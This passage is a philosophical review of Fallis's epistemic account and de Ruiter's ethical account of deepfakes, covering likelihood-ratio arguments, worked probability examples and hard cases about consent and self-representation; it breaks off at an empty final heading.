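# Fallis and de Ruiter on deepfakes: the loss of evidence and the wrong to the person

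## What are the two papers about, and what prompted them?

A deepfake is a realistic video, sound recording or image, made with machine learning, that shows people doing or saying things they did not do or say, or events that did not happen. The name combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning used to make them. It comes from a Reddit user who posted as "deepfakes" and, in late 2017, put the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. Philosophers began discussing deepfakes within a year. Two papers in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* became standard references, one on how deepfakes affect knowledge and the other on what makes a deepfake wrong.

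Don Fallis, a professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University, published *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* online on 6 August 2020. He works in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and had become interested in lying and deception, which he treats as attempts to interfere with what other people know. Deepfakes gave him another case to study, as he explains in Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*. News media were already warning of an "infopocalypse" in which nobody could tell real from fake. Fallis wanted to know exactly why deepfakes threaten knowledge, and he argues that they reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers.

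In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, published online on 10 June 2021, Adrienne de Ruiter asks whether deepfakes are wrong in themselves and, if not, what makes the wrongful ones wrong. She wrote the paper at the University of Humanistic Studies in Utrecht. Her research concerns human vulnerability in ethics and political theory, according to the short biography beside her essay *Why we should rethink our moral intuitions about deepfakes*. She cites Fallis's paper. She objected that earlier literature dwelt on the consequences of deepfakes and paid much less attention to their moral character. She defends what later writers call a right to digital self-representation.

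The journal published both papers in the same issue, volume 34, number 4. They hardly compete, since Fallis worries about the viewer and de Ruiter about the person depicted, who may be wronged even if no viewer believes the deepfake. Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford writing in 2026, still lists both papers among the existing accounts of the harm that deepfakes do.

### Making a deepfake, then and now

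When Fallis and de Ruiter wrote, there were two main ways to make a deepfake video. In facial re-enactment, an actor performs on camera, and someone else's face in an existing recording takes on the actor's expressions. Justus Thies and colleagues presented Face2Face, a system that does this in real time, at a computer-vision conference in 2016. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes a demonstration in which an actor contorts his face and George W. Bush's face on a computer screen does the same. The other method, used for the Reddit videos, is the face swap, which keeps the body and scene of an existing video but replaces the face.

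Either way, the software needs pictures to learn from. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron mention a *New York Times* reporter who put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body with a free program called FakeApp. He used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic.

De Ruiter attributes the gain in realism to generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of competing neural networks (programs that adjust their many internal numbers as they work through examples). The generator produces fake footage, and the discriminator compares it with real footage of the same face and rejects whatever it can tell apart. Each rejection leads to an adjustment that makes the generator's next attempts harder to reject. De Ruiter points out that publishing a way to detect fakes can help developers make better ones. For example,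 researchers once found that people in deepfakes blinked unnaturally. Once such a finding is public, developers can feed it to the discriminator, which then rejects every fake with that flaw.

Software could also alter recorded voices. In 2017 researchers at Princeton and Adobe showed a program called VoCo that let users change what a recorded speaker said by typing new words into the transcript.

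The technology was not quite good enough yet. Rini conceded in 2020 that the output "isn't entirely convincing", and she wrote to raise the alarm before the damage began. Part of the early literature is therefore prediction, which is best judged separately from the analysis. An account of what convincing fakes would do to knowledge can be right even if such fakes arrive late or do less harm than their early critics feared.

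Videos can deceive without machine learning. People had long slowed them down, cut them misleadingly or put false captions on them, and researchers call the results "cheap fakes" or "shallowfakes". Taylor Matthews, in *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, gives the example of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. A slowed-down recording of her speech led many viewers to conclude that she was drunk. De Ruiter cites a report of a more serious case, in which people re-uploaded a real video of a person burning alive with false labels, and it incited violence in Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma.

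A cheap fake alters or misdescribes an existing recording, while a deepfake can supply realistic footage of something that no camera ever recorded. Despite the name, the difference isn't price, as de Ruiter notes that free apps had already made deepfakes cheap. Whether an original recording exists affects how easily fact-checkers can check a fake. Chesney and Citron open their article with a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. In the genuine picture she tears up a shooting target. Fact-checkers could expose the fake quickly because the original was already circulating widely, though many people believed the fake anyway. When a generator has invented the whole scene, there may be no original to find.

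The tools of 2026 have moved further in that direction. Video generators no longer need an actor's performance to paste a face onto, because they can produce a short scene with matching speech and sound from a typed description. Most of these programs start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the description is left, instead of using a contest between generator and discriminator. Voice generators can imitate a speaker from a short sample. As a result, some definitions from 2020 no longer fit well. Rini, for example, describes a deepfake as a model of one person laid over a recording of another. Fallis's definition fits better because he contrasts deepfakes with videos that come about by "traditional photographic means", which covers scenes generated from text as well as face swaps.

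Deepfakes were used for fraud and propaganda before the newest tools appeared. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor cites an audio deepfake that cost a British energy firm about £200,000 in late 2019, and a video from early 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appears to tell his soldiers to surrender. Cavedon-Taylor also warns that writers who define deepfakes as false may overlook harmless or informative uses, because the same technology can depict events that did happen.

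This literature pays most attention to politics, which was never the main use of deepfakes. In October 2019 the cybersecurity company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos online were pornographic. De Ruiter adds that most of these were face swaps that targeted celebrities. Rini puts the sample at about 15,000 videos, nearly double the number from earlier that year. Some makers used the Reddit apps on friends and classmates. The 96% is a share of videos and doesn't measure how many people watched each one or how much harm it did. It also predates the wide availability of generators that work from a typed description, so it is not a current figure. Cavedon-Taylor still counts pornographic face swaps of famous women and private individuals among the most prevalent uses. The figure also helps explain the two papers, because a theory that locates the harm of deepfakes only in deceived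 viewers explains little about a video whose audience knows it is fake, and in 2019 a great many deepfakes were probably of that sort.

### The warnings of 2018 to 2020

The number of academic articles on deepfakes rose from three in 2018 to more than 250 in 2020, according to a count cited in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*. Few were by philosophers. Rini wrote that she knew of no philosophical work on the subject, although one short piece had appeared in August 2018 in the journal that later published Fallis and de Ruiter.

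That piece was an editor's letter by Floridi (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes and a Future of Ectypes*. Most of it concerns art and authenticity. One of its examples is the speech that John F. Kennedy was on his way to deliver in Dallas when he was shot. In 2018 a company released a recording of it, in a voice that software had synthesised after analysing 831 of Kennedy's speeches and interviews. The words came from Kennedy's own text, but he never spoke them. Floridi proposed the term "ectype" for a copy like this, which has a special tie to its source. He warned that digital technology seemed to undermine people's confidence that what they see and hear is genuine. But he was fairly relaxed about this, and thought that "what the digital breaks it can also repair", through software that detects forgeries and registers that record where a work came from.

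Chesney and Citron were much less relaxed. Their article is a long survey of possible harms, from blackmail to faked atrocities in wartime, and nearly all of these depend on somebody believing a fake. An exception, which they place last, is the liar's dividend, their name for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. The liar does not have to fabricate anything, as long as the public has heard of deepfakes and finds the excuse plausible. Chesney and Citron conclude that the dividend grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds, because teaching people to doubt videos also makes the liar's denial more believable.

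In 2019 this was a prediction. Rini reports a case from 2018, when the public was not ready for such a denial. A journalist accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexual harassment and released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he only ever heard himself through his own body. Hardly anyone believed him, and he soon resigned.

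Rini thinks the case illustrates how recordings benefit everyone. Most of what people know they have learned from what others told them, which philosophers call testimony. Trusting testimony is reasonable partly because speakers who turn out to be insincere or incompetent lose their reputations. Rini calls recordings an epistemic backstop because they help to enforce this penalty. Sometimes a recording exposes a false statement after the fact, which she calls acute correction. Her main example is the tape that revealed, after months of denials, that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry. More often, she thinks, people take care over what they say because they know they might be recorded. She calls this passive regulation and considers it the more important function.

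A recording can play this part because its value as evidence does not depend on anyone's honesty. Cavedon-Taylor quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who argues that a photograph keeps all its value as a document even if the photographer won't vouch for it as a true record, whereas a statement depends on the speaker's willingness to stand behind it. Convincing fakes threaten that independence, since viewers would again have to ask who made the video and why.

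Rini's case has limits, and she admits some of them. The backstop covers public events much better than private life, where few people expect a camera. She says she suspects that lying has declined since recording devices became common, and she offers examples rather than measurements. If passive regulation was always weak, its loss would do less harm than she fears.

Rini's argument was circulating before Fallis's paper came out. She posted a draft, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2019), in June 2019, and that November she and Fallis both spoke to a reporter for the Axios article *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). Fallis said there that once fakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". In his paper, he notes that Rini, Floridi and the philosopher Deborah Johnson had already warned about deepfakes, but he thought an explanation of the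 threat was still missing.

### Two ideas from philosophy

De Ruiter's argument draws on a rule from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we should never treat people merely as means but always also as ends in themselves. The rule allows passengers to use a bus driver as a means of getting across town, because the driver has agreed to the job and can leave it. But someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep treats the lender merely as a means, because hiding his intention prevents her from deciding for herself what happens to her money. The rule belongs to deontology, a tradition of ethics that judges an act by whether it respects certain norms, while consequentialism judges it by its results. On Kant's view, the borrower has wronged the lender even if she is rich and never misses the money.

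Fallis relies on an idea about knowledge that is much older than Kant. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the belief must be well founded, or "justified" in the usual term. Suppose a woman dislikes a minister and for that reason alone believes that he took a bribe. If he did take one, her belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because she would have believed the same of an honest man she disliked. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists of and whether knowledge requires anything further, but they agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge.

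So there is more than one way to deprive people of knowledge, and Fallis told Northeastern Global News that he had set out to ask about each. A deepfake can give viewers a false belief. The existence of deepfakes can also stop them from believing something true, or leave them with a true belief that they no longer have good enough reason to hold. This matters for videos because people use them to learn about events too distant in time or space to witness.

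## How do deepfakes reduce what a video tells us?

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis argues that deepfakes lead to false beliefs, missed truths and poorly founded true beliefs because videos "now carry less information about the events that they depict". He takes the exact meaning of "information" from the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

Skyrms's account concerns signals. A signal is anything a receiver can observe that may indicate how things stand, such as a bird's alarm call or a video. Call the video R and the event it shows S. The video carries the information that S happened if

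P(R|S) > P(R|not-S)

which means that such a video is more likely to turn up if the event happened than if it did not. The amount of information grows with the likelihood ratio, P(R|S) divided by P(R|not-S), as Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) explain in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, where they restate Fallis's formulas before criticising him. At a ratio of 1 the video is worthless as evidence, because it was just as likely to appear either way.

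A convincing video of an event that did not happen is a false positive. For most of film's history, false positives were slow and expensive to make, so P(R|not-S) was very low and the ratio was large. Deepfakes raise P(R|not-S), which lowers the ratio. Even an unaltered, genuine recording then carries less information, because its value as evidence depends on what else could have produced a video just like it.

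Fallis compares this to mimicry among snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same bands, as Harris (2022) recounts in *Real Fakes*. The bands are a very good sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but a weaker sign where king snakes live too, even though the coral snakes there are just as venomous.

How much deepfakes reduce the information in a video depends on how well the viewer can tell fake from genuine. A fake that fools nobody does not make genuine videos less informative. Similarly, when king snakes move into an area with coral snakes, a specialist who can tell their patterns apart loses no information, but a novice does.

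### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Given everything a viewer knows beforehand, the chance that a politician took a bribe is 5%. If he took one, a video of it comes out with probability 0.5. If he did not, a convincing fake comes out with probability 0.005, so the likelihood ratio is 100.

Among 20,000 politicians like him, 1,000 would have taken bribes, and 500 of those would appear in genuine videos. Of the 19,000 honest ones, 95 would appear in fakes. A viewer who sees one of these 595 videos can therefore be 84% confident that the bribe happened, because 500 of them are genuine.

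Now suppose faking becomes easier and the probability of a fake rises to 0.05. There are still 500 genuine videos, but now there are 950 fakes. The ratio falls to 10, and the viewer's justified confidence falls to about 34%. If viewers learn to spot half the fakes and never reject a genuine video, 475 undetected fakes remain and justified confidence rises to about 51%.

These figures show all three harms. A viewer who still believes such videos, which used to be sensible, is now wrong about 950 of 1,450, or nearly two-thirds. A viewer who stops believing them fails to learn of 500 real bribes. And even when the trusting viewer is right, the belief comes from a source that is wrong more often than not.

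The viewer's justified confidence also depends on how likely the bribe was to begin with. The table shows that confidence after seeing the video, for three starting probabilities.

| Situation | Ratio | Starting chance 1% | Starting chance 5% | Starting chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few fakes | 100 | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| Ten times as many fakes | 10 | 9% | 34% | 91% |
| The same, but viewers spot half | 20 | 17% | 51% | 95% |

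The extra fakes hardly change our final confidence if the politician was already under strong suspicion, but if he had a clean record, they lower it from about even to unlikely. The ratio and the final confidence are easy to confuse. Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate Fallis's argument with a video whose probability of being true falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the starting chance was 50%, the video is now worthless as evidence. If it was 5%, the video still has a ratio of 19 and is good evidence.

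### Can a signal survive its fakes?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. They point out that animal signals remain informative despite a good deal of cheating, because several mechanisms keep most signals honest. Nestlings beg honestly because parent and chick both want the chick fed. A peacock's tail takes so much energy to grow that a weak bird cannot grow a good one. Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call the others.

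The two philosophers argue that photography has similar protections. People who share family albums or sell things on eBay usually want accurate pictures, and so do the people looking at them. A child can photograph a real scene with a phone, but altering the picture convincingly takes extra work. Newspapers and scientific journals punish contributors who doctor images. They conclude that a photograph is still more likely to be accurate than misleading.

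That may be true of photographs in general, but a viewer usually wants to know about a particular kind of video. Millions of genuine holiday pictures don't raise the ratio for videos of politicians taking bribes. Common interest is also weakest for videos of that kind, since a politician's enemies may gain from misleading voters.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga's other main argument is that many false beliefs do little harm. A bee that visits a fake flower with no pollen wastes only a moment, so it may do well to keep visiting flowers even where fakes outnumber real ones. If the fakes were carnivorous, even a few would make this a bad habit. Likewise, if most deepfakes showed cats in funny situations, people could reasonably keep trusting videos and tolerate some false beliefs about cats. Atencia-Linares and Artiga call a signal reliable in a broad sense if receivers do better, on average, by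 trusting it than by ignoring it.

This is a good reason to act on a video, but it does not address Fallis's argument, which is about knowledge, and the bee does not know which flowers have pollen. Some errors also cause large losses. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong reportedly transferred $35 million after fraudsters imitated the voice of a company director he had spoken to before.

They add that deepfakes depend on people's trust in videos. If people stopped believing videos, faking them would be pointless, so fakes and genuine videos should settle into some balance. But videos may not carry much information at that balance. Some fakers also don't need to be believed. Harris describes propaganda that spreads incompatible stories until people hesitate to believe anything, and someone with that aim has no reason to stop when trust falls.

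### Is faking still costly?

Much of the case for optimism rests on how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake in 2022. It required a graphics processor, skill in editing pictures and dubbing sound, considerable time, and plenty of good footage of two people who looked alike. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, also stresses this difficulty. In the video of Zelenskyy's supposed surrender, his head sits off-centre on his neck, and his face and neck are different colours. The most effective deepfakes relied on skilled impersonators who already resembled the target.

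This premise is out of date. With Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, or OpenAI's Sora 2, released that September, a typed description is enough to fake a video, and the user needs no editing skill or lookalike. Faking a particular minister can still take some effort, because commercial services restrict the depiction of real public figures, but an invented riot or flood doesn't have to include any. A fake can now take less effort than a real recording, since someone who wants to film a genuine bribe has to be in the room.

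Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that the signal might stop being effective if honest and dishonest images became equally easy to produce. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), an article in the *George Washington Law Review*, predicts that fakes will eventually cost nothing to make and that nobody will be able to expose them by examining their content. The only difference between a fake and a real video would then be whether the event happened, which is what the viewer hoped to learn.

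*Deepest Fakes* also states flatly that laypeople cannot tell today's deepfakes from genuine media. The study it cites for this is from 2021, so it did not test videos from Veo 3 or Sora 2, which are probably harder to spot.

Being somewhat better than guessing at spotting fakes helps a viewer only modestly. A viewer who accepts 70% of genuine videos and 50% of fakes is 60% accurate on an equal mix. In the invented example, after the rise in fakes, this viewer accepts 350 genuine videos and 475 fakes. When the viewer judges a video to be real, the justified confidence that the bribe happened is therefore about 42%, compared with 34% for someone who cannot tell genuine videos from fakes at all.

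Experts can fail to detect fakes even in the kind of image they know best. In a 2019 experiment, researchers inserted fake tumours into CT scans and showed them to three radiologists, who missed the deception about 90% of the time. They still missed it about 60% of the time after the researchers told them that some tumours were fake. Three people and one type of medical image cannot establish a general rate.

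None of this shows how often people meet convincing fakes of events that matter to them. *Deepest Fakes* reports that a September 2024 search of all US federal and state cases for the term "deepfake" returned only twenty, though court records lag behind events and the search predates the newest generators. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that whether people believe visual misinformation is complicated and need not depend on its technical quality. Fakes have become far easier to make, as Fallis feared, but it is hard to say how much P(R|not-S) has risen for any given kind of video.

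### Which fakes do the damage?

The threat from fakes may not depend on how many there are. Harris distinguishes three views of when fakes threaten knowledge. On the existence view, which he thinks the snake comparison most naturally suggests, the damage comes from convincing and relevant fakes that are actually in circulation. A huge number of pornographic deepfakes need not weaken the evidence provided by a video of a politician giving a speech, just as fake barns in a region do not stop anyone from recognising a cow.

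Harris objects that the existence view ignores what could easily have happened. Suppose a genuine video shows a politician using a slur, and no relevant deepfakes exist, but the politician's opponents were about to release a fake of the same act and dropped the plan only when the genuine video surfaced. Viewers who believe the video are right, but they could very easily have believed a fake instead.

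Harris also rejects the view that the mere ability to make fakes reduces what a video tells us, because the same reasoning would discredit sources that we can trust. Anyone can lie, yet people still learn things from each other. Film studios could fake footage long before deepfakes, at great expense, and this did not make video worthless. And if a society of saints had the software but no temptation to use it, their videos would still be trustworthy.

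Harris settles on the propensity view, according to which the threat depends on how likely convincing and relevant fakes are to appear. That likelihood depends on some people's ability and motivation to circulate fakes, and on other people's ability and motivation to remove them. This explains why a video of a politician uttering a slur is more suspect than one of the same politician uttering a platitude. The software can make both, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude.

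The propensity view also fits Fallis's formula better than the snake example does, because P(R|not-S) is a probability rather than a count. The view suggests that cheap generators should do the most harm where people already had a motive to fake videos and only the cost had stopped them.

Harris is fairly optimistic that people can deal with this problem by getting their videos through channels they have reason to trust, such as an established broadcaster. A fake is less likely to appear there, so the same footage is stronger evidence than it would be on an unknown account. But relying on such channels limits what people can learn, because a stranger's phone may hold the only recording of an important event.

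Habgood-Coote argues that viewers were never relying on the picture alone. When people trust a thermometer, they depend on those who designed, made and maintained it to standards. Similarly, recordings are trustworthy when photographers, editors and publishers follow suitable norms. Passing off a deepfake as real breaks those norms, but people have been breaking them since the early days of photography. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of its supposed atrocities, which he made by posing actors and replacing their heads in the photographs. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles of the Spanish–American War. That year, an editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked.

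News photographs later became more trustworthy, largely because photojournalists built a professional identity around accuracy and came to treat faking as a disgrace. Habgood-Coote argues that if deepfakes make it impossible to learn from recordings, then the earlier fakery did too, which hardly anyone wants to accept. The history shows that norms can restore trust, but they worked on newspapers and photographers who had reputations to protect, unlike anonymous accounts.

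Courts already consider evidence beyond the video itself when deciding how much weight to give it. In a 2024 New York case, one side argued that some videos deserved little weight because they could be deepfakes. The court gave them great weight because there was clear evidence that they were reliable.

Habgood-Coote calls the loss that Fallis describes "merely quantitative", contrasting it with Rini's fear that recordings will stop being an independent check on what people say. The label is fair, but the drop from 84% to 34% in the example is large enough to change what a sensible viewer believes.

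### True beliefs by luck

Fallis says little about viewers who correctly believe a genuine video, but he suggests that they may lack knowledge because "one's process of forming beliefs is not sufficiently reliable". Carlson, another philosopher, sees this as a new form of scepticism, similar in some ways to the old worry that our senses might deceive us. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, develops the point through a well-known thought experiment. Henry drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. He happens to look at the one real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he could easily have looked at a fake.

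Matthews transfers the case to a hospital. A radiologist called Derek examines a scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. Unknown to him, a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. Derek used his skill and got the right answer, but he would have been wrong if he had picked up another scan.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard explains such cases with a safety condition. A belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. A belief could easily have been false if it would be false in a world very similar to the actual one, however low the odds. Pritchard wants the condition to explain why someone with a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will.

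Matthews then changes the story so that the batch contains only one fake. Derek could still have picked it up in a world very like his own, so on Pritchard's account he still lacks knowledge. The same applies to anyone who watches videos online, where a sophisticated deepfake may be rare but is never a remote possibility. Pritchard's account therefore seems to imply that people know almost nothing from online videos, including the genuine ones. This conclusion is much stronger than Fallis's, because on his account one fake among thousands of videos barely changes the ratio.

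Matthews treats this as a problem for Pritchard and considers two solutions. The first is to train viewers to judge online material better, though the experiment with CT scans gives limited reason to think this would work. The second comes from the philosopher John Greco, who requires for knowledge only that a person's ability produce true beliefs "almost always" in the relevant surroundings. On this view, a single fake would not deprive Derek of knowledge, but a large number still would.

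Greco's condition makes the frequency of fakes matter again, as it does for Fallis. It is also hard to meet. In the invented example, about one video in six was fake before faking became easier, so the viewer who was 84% confident did not know about the bribe even then. When fakes multiplied, that viewer lost good evidence rather than knowledge.

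## What makes a deepfake wrong?

Fallis explains what viewers lose when deepfakes spread, while de Ruiter asks what complaint the person in the video has. She first asks whether the technology is wrong regardless of its effects, using Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to answer.

A deepfake need not deceive anyone, although deception is the obvious objection to deepfakes. Deceiving someone requires actually misleading them, not just trying to. One husband made a video that put his wife on a late-night talk show, and it could hardly deceive her, since she knew she had never been there. Similarly, when software recreates the voice of someone who can no longer speak because of illness, the family know where the sound comes from.

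De Ruiter accepts that deepfakes may gravely damage trust in recordings, but she considers this a side effect. It does not make deepfakes wrong in themselves, just as exposing customers to hackers does not make online banking software wrong in itself. Deepfakes are also not wrong in themselves just because people could easily do harm with them, since people could also do harm with a chainsaw or a curling iron.

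De Ruiter does see a difference between chainsaws, which have an innocent main purpose, and deepfake software, which exists to make footage that is not genuine. Films and video games also show things that never happened, and few people condemn them for that. But a film records actors playing their parts and a game shows invented characters, while a deepfake makes a real person appear to say or do something, possibly without that person's consent.

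Such footage is most useful when the person cannot appear in it or does not want to. In the case of the lost voice, it helps people do what they want to do. When the person is unwilling, it overrides their wishes, and a stranger can easily make it because the software needs few pictures or recordings. Because the technology lends itself to using people merely as means, de Ruiter calls it morally suspect, but not wrong in itself. She kept to this view in a later essay. According to the summary on her Psyche author page, *Adrienne de Ruiter*, deepfakes upset the usual categories of deception and authenticity, "but that doesn't necessarily make them unethical".

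### Judging a particular deepfake

De Ruiter judges each deepfake by whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A deepfake can be acceptable if the person agrees to it, or at least if the maker has no reason to expect them to object, as long as it is clearly labeled and made without malice.

Intent has to count because a deepfake can be wrong even if it passes the other two tests. Suppose an extremist politician's campaign, hoping to stir up ethnic tension and win votes, secretly orders a deepfake of the politician making inflammatory remarks about a minority. The politician agrees to it, and the recording is plainly fake, so the remarks are easy to disown. Making it is wrong even though the politician doesn't object and the public isn't misled about whether the recording is real. But the victims are the minority rather than the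 person shown, and a real speech could have wronged them in the same way. This wrong is therefore not distinctive of deepfakes, and de Ruiter looks for the distinctive wrong in the objection of the person shown.

De Ruiter thinks a sexual deepfake would wrong the woman in it even if nobody else ever saw it, so she finds other scholars' emphasis on damage to the victim's reputation too narrow. She prefers to describe the wrong as "persona plagiarism", a term from Diakopoulos and Johnson. It is plagiarism in reverse, because the maker of a deepfake credits someone else with words or actions that the maker chose. She thinks this term fits better than Chesney and Citron's "digital impersonation", because someone who makes a sexual deepfake usually isn't pretending to be the woman. He is deciding what she appears to do, which de Ruiter calls a kind of virtual coercion.

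### Why the face and voice matter

De Ruiter argues that Kant does little to explain how deepfaking someone against their wishes differs from ignoring their wishes in some other way, because he identifies a person with the mind and above all with the will. His rule explains why it is wrong to put a woman's face in a video against her will, but it would equally explain why it is wrong to spend her money against her will.

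De Ruiter therefore adds an idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people do not *have* a body but *are* one. Others recognise us by our face and voice, and we use both to show them who we are. Writers on face transplants had already stressed this connection, and in 2003 the Royal College of Surgeons of England described the face as central to how we understand our own identity. In de Ruiter's view, a person's social identity forms through their interactions with others, and a deepfake lets a stranger interfere in that process using the features by which others know the person.

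De Ruiter supports this with interviews from a news article. Kate, whose face someone had put into a sex video, said that an edited still picture can look obviously unreal, but with a face that reacts and moves "there's this panic that you have no control". Another woman, Tina, described how gross it felt to see her face where it didn't belong. A few interviews cannot show how most victims feel, and Kate was also afraid that people would believe the video. But Tina's reaction suggests that the use of a person's face matters, apart from what viewers believe.

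De Ruiter derives from this a right to digital self-representation. Others may not manipulate digital data of a person's image or voice to make hyper-realistic footage that presents the person in ways they would object to. The right does not give people full control over how others represent them online, so a newspaper could still print an unflattering photograph. It is a moral right, and she leaves its exact scope and legal form to later work.

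### Hard cases

Two reasons support the right: a deepfake overrides a person's will, and it interferes with how others know that person. Usually both apply, but sometimes only one does.

In a 2018 video, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the words. If Obama had objected, the right as de Ruiter states it would forbid the video, since it makes no exception for labelled fakes, satire or politicians. That seems too strict, because viewers who understand the joke will hardly think differently of Obama, and the only reason against the video is his objection. The best repair is probably to say that the public's interest in mocking powerful people can outweigh a politician's objection, though de Ruiter does not say so. A sexual deepfake of the same politician would be much harder to excuse in this way.

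De Ruiter's right doesn't cover a realistic oil painting, even if the subject hates it as much as a deepfake, because the painter doesn't manipulate digital data. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, defends a similar distinction. A painter or caricaturist interprets the subject, so the picture is the artist's own act, whereas deepfake software processes the subject's features to generate what looks like an act by the subject. This is convincing for a caricature, but less so for a drawing so lifelike that the artist can pass it off as a photograph, which would interfere with how others know the person just as a deepfake would. De Ruiter's reasons against deepfakes seem to apply to such a drawing, even though the wording of her right does not.

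Kirkpatrick also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a sexual deepfake from a woman's public pictures with technology that guarantees nobody else can ever learn of it. Kirkpatrick thinks that the man still wrongs her and that de Ruiter cannot explain why, because a video that nobody else sees does not change how others know her. But this objection affects only one of de Ruiter's two reasons. On the other, the man still wrongs the woman by using her merely as a means, just as Kant's borrower wrongs a lender who never misses the money. However, this reason does not depend on her face or voice, which were supposed to make the wrong distinctive.

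The secret deepfake may not wrong her. Most people would not say that a private sexual fantasy wrongs anyone, and a file that nobody else can open may seem little different. Kirkpatrick replies that the file, unlike a fantasy that stays in the mind, is an object someone has made from her likeness. He admits that intuitions differ and that he is writing for people who share his. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* describes a less extreme example from the philosopher Paula Sweeney, in which John makes a digital duplicate of his former partner, Abigail, to continue their relationship. Sweeney considers this a form of harassment because he keeps Abigail in a relationship that she wants to be over.

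A deepfake can also show something the person really did. In another of Kirkpatrick's examples, a body double re-enacts a scene that a pornographic actor willingly filmed, and software adds the actor's face, so that the copy matches the original frame by frame. Kirkpatrick believes this wrongs the actor, although it reveals nothing false or private. He compares it to a creditor who forges a debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the sum owed. The amount is correct, but writing the cheque was up to the debtor. De Ruiter might answer that the actor can object to the copy while being happy with the original, but the right she describes concerns how footage presents people, and the copy presents the actor exactly as the original did.

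De Ruiter can more easily explain what is wrong with a deepfake that expresses a truth its subject would rather not discuss. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, give the example of the actress Portia de Rossi. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of her with her girlfriend, but respectable publications did not discuss her sexuality as long as she didn't. If someone had released a deepfake in which she announced that she was a lesbian, she would have had to confirm or deny it. The announcement would have been true, but the deepfake would still have been wrong on de Ruiter's view because de Rossi did not want anyone to portray her making it.

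The dead cannot object, so de Ruiter proposes asking the next of kin. They usually know best what the person wanted, although they sometimes disagree when a lot of money is at stake. The Dalí Museum in Florida, where a deepfake of Salvador Dalí greets visitors, had permission from the Dalí Foundation because he left no surviving relatives. The actor Robin Williams used his will to prohibit commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. Asking relatives is sensible, but it fits only the part of de Ruiter's account that concerns respect for a person's earlier wishes, because the dead no longer take part in forming a social identity.

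The "would object" condition could cover too much, since people can object to almost anything, but the right applies only to hyper-realistic manipulation, which excludes gossip, biographies and cartoons. If the wife turns out to hate her husband's talk-show video, it seems reasonable to say that he has wronged her slightly and should delete it. But on de Ruiter's account, a failed joke and a sexual deepfake violate the same fundamental right, and de Ruiter offers no measure of how serious a violation is.

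The test can also miss deepfakes that are wrong, such as a sexual deepfake of a baby, who has no opinion about appearing in it. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, avoids this problem by requiring actual consent. Children cannot give consent, so a sexual deepfake of a child always wrongs the child. Requiring consent also protects adults better, because a maker who only has to guess whether a stranger would object has a strong incentive to guess that they wouldn't.

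### Is this a new kind of wrong?

The wrong de Ruiter describes differs from defamation, which damages someone's reputation with a falsehood. Benn points out that a fake image of child abuse plainly wrongs the child without portraying the child as wicked or ridiculous. Invasion of privacy does not fit well either, because a sexual deepfake made from a public holiday picture reveals nothing about the person's private life.

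The wrong done by deepfakes is harder to separate from older photo editing. Benn notes that photographers were combining negatives by the 1850s, and Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* argues from this history that people could make deepfakes less hurtful by becoming sceptical of all realistic images again. Scepticism would help a victim whose friends might otherwise believe the video, but would do little for someone like Tina, who was upset to see her face in it at all.

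Rini and Cohen concede that older methods could already cause the harms that worry them most in public life. In 2016 someone cut a word from a speech by the governor of Jakarta, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran. He lost his post and went to prison for blasphemy. They argue that jealous colleagues and bored teenagers can now do what used to take a skilled forger. So the wrong, though distinct from defamation, predates machine learning.

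### Rival explanations

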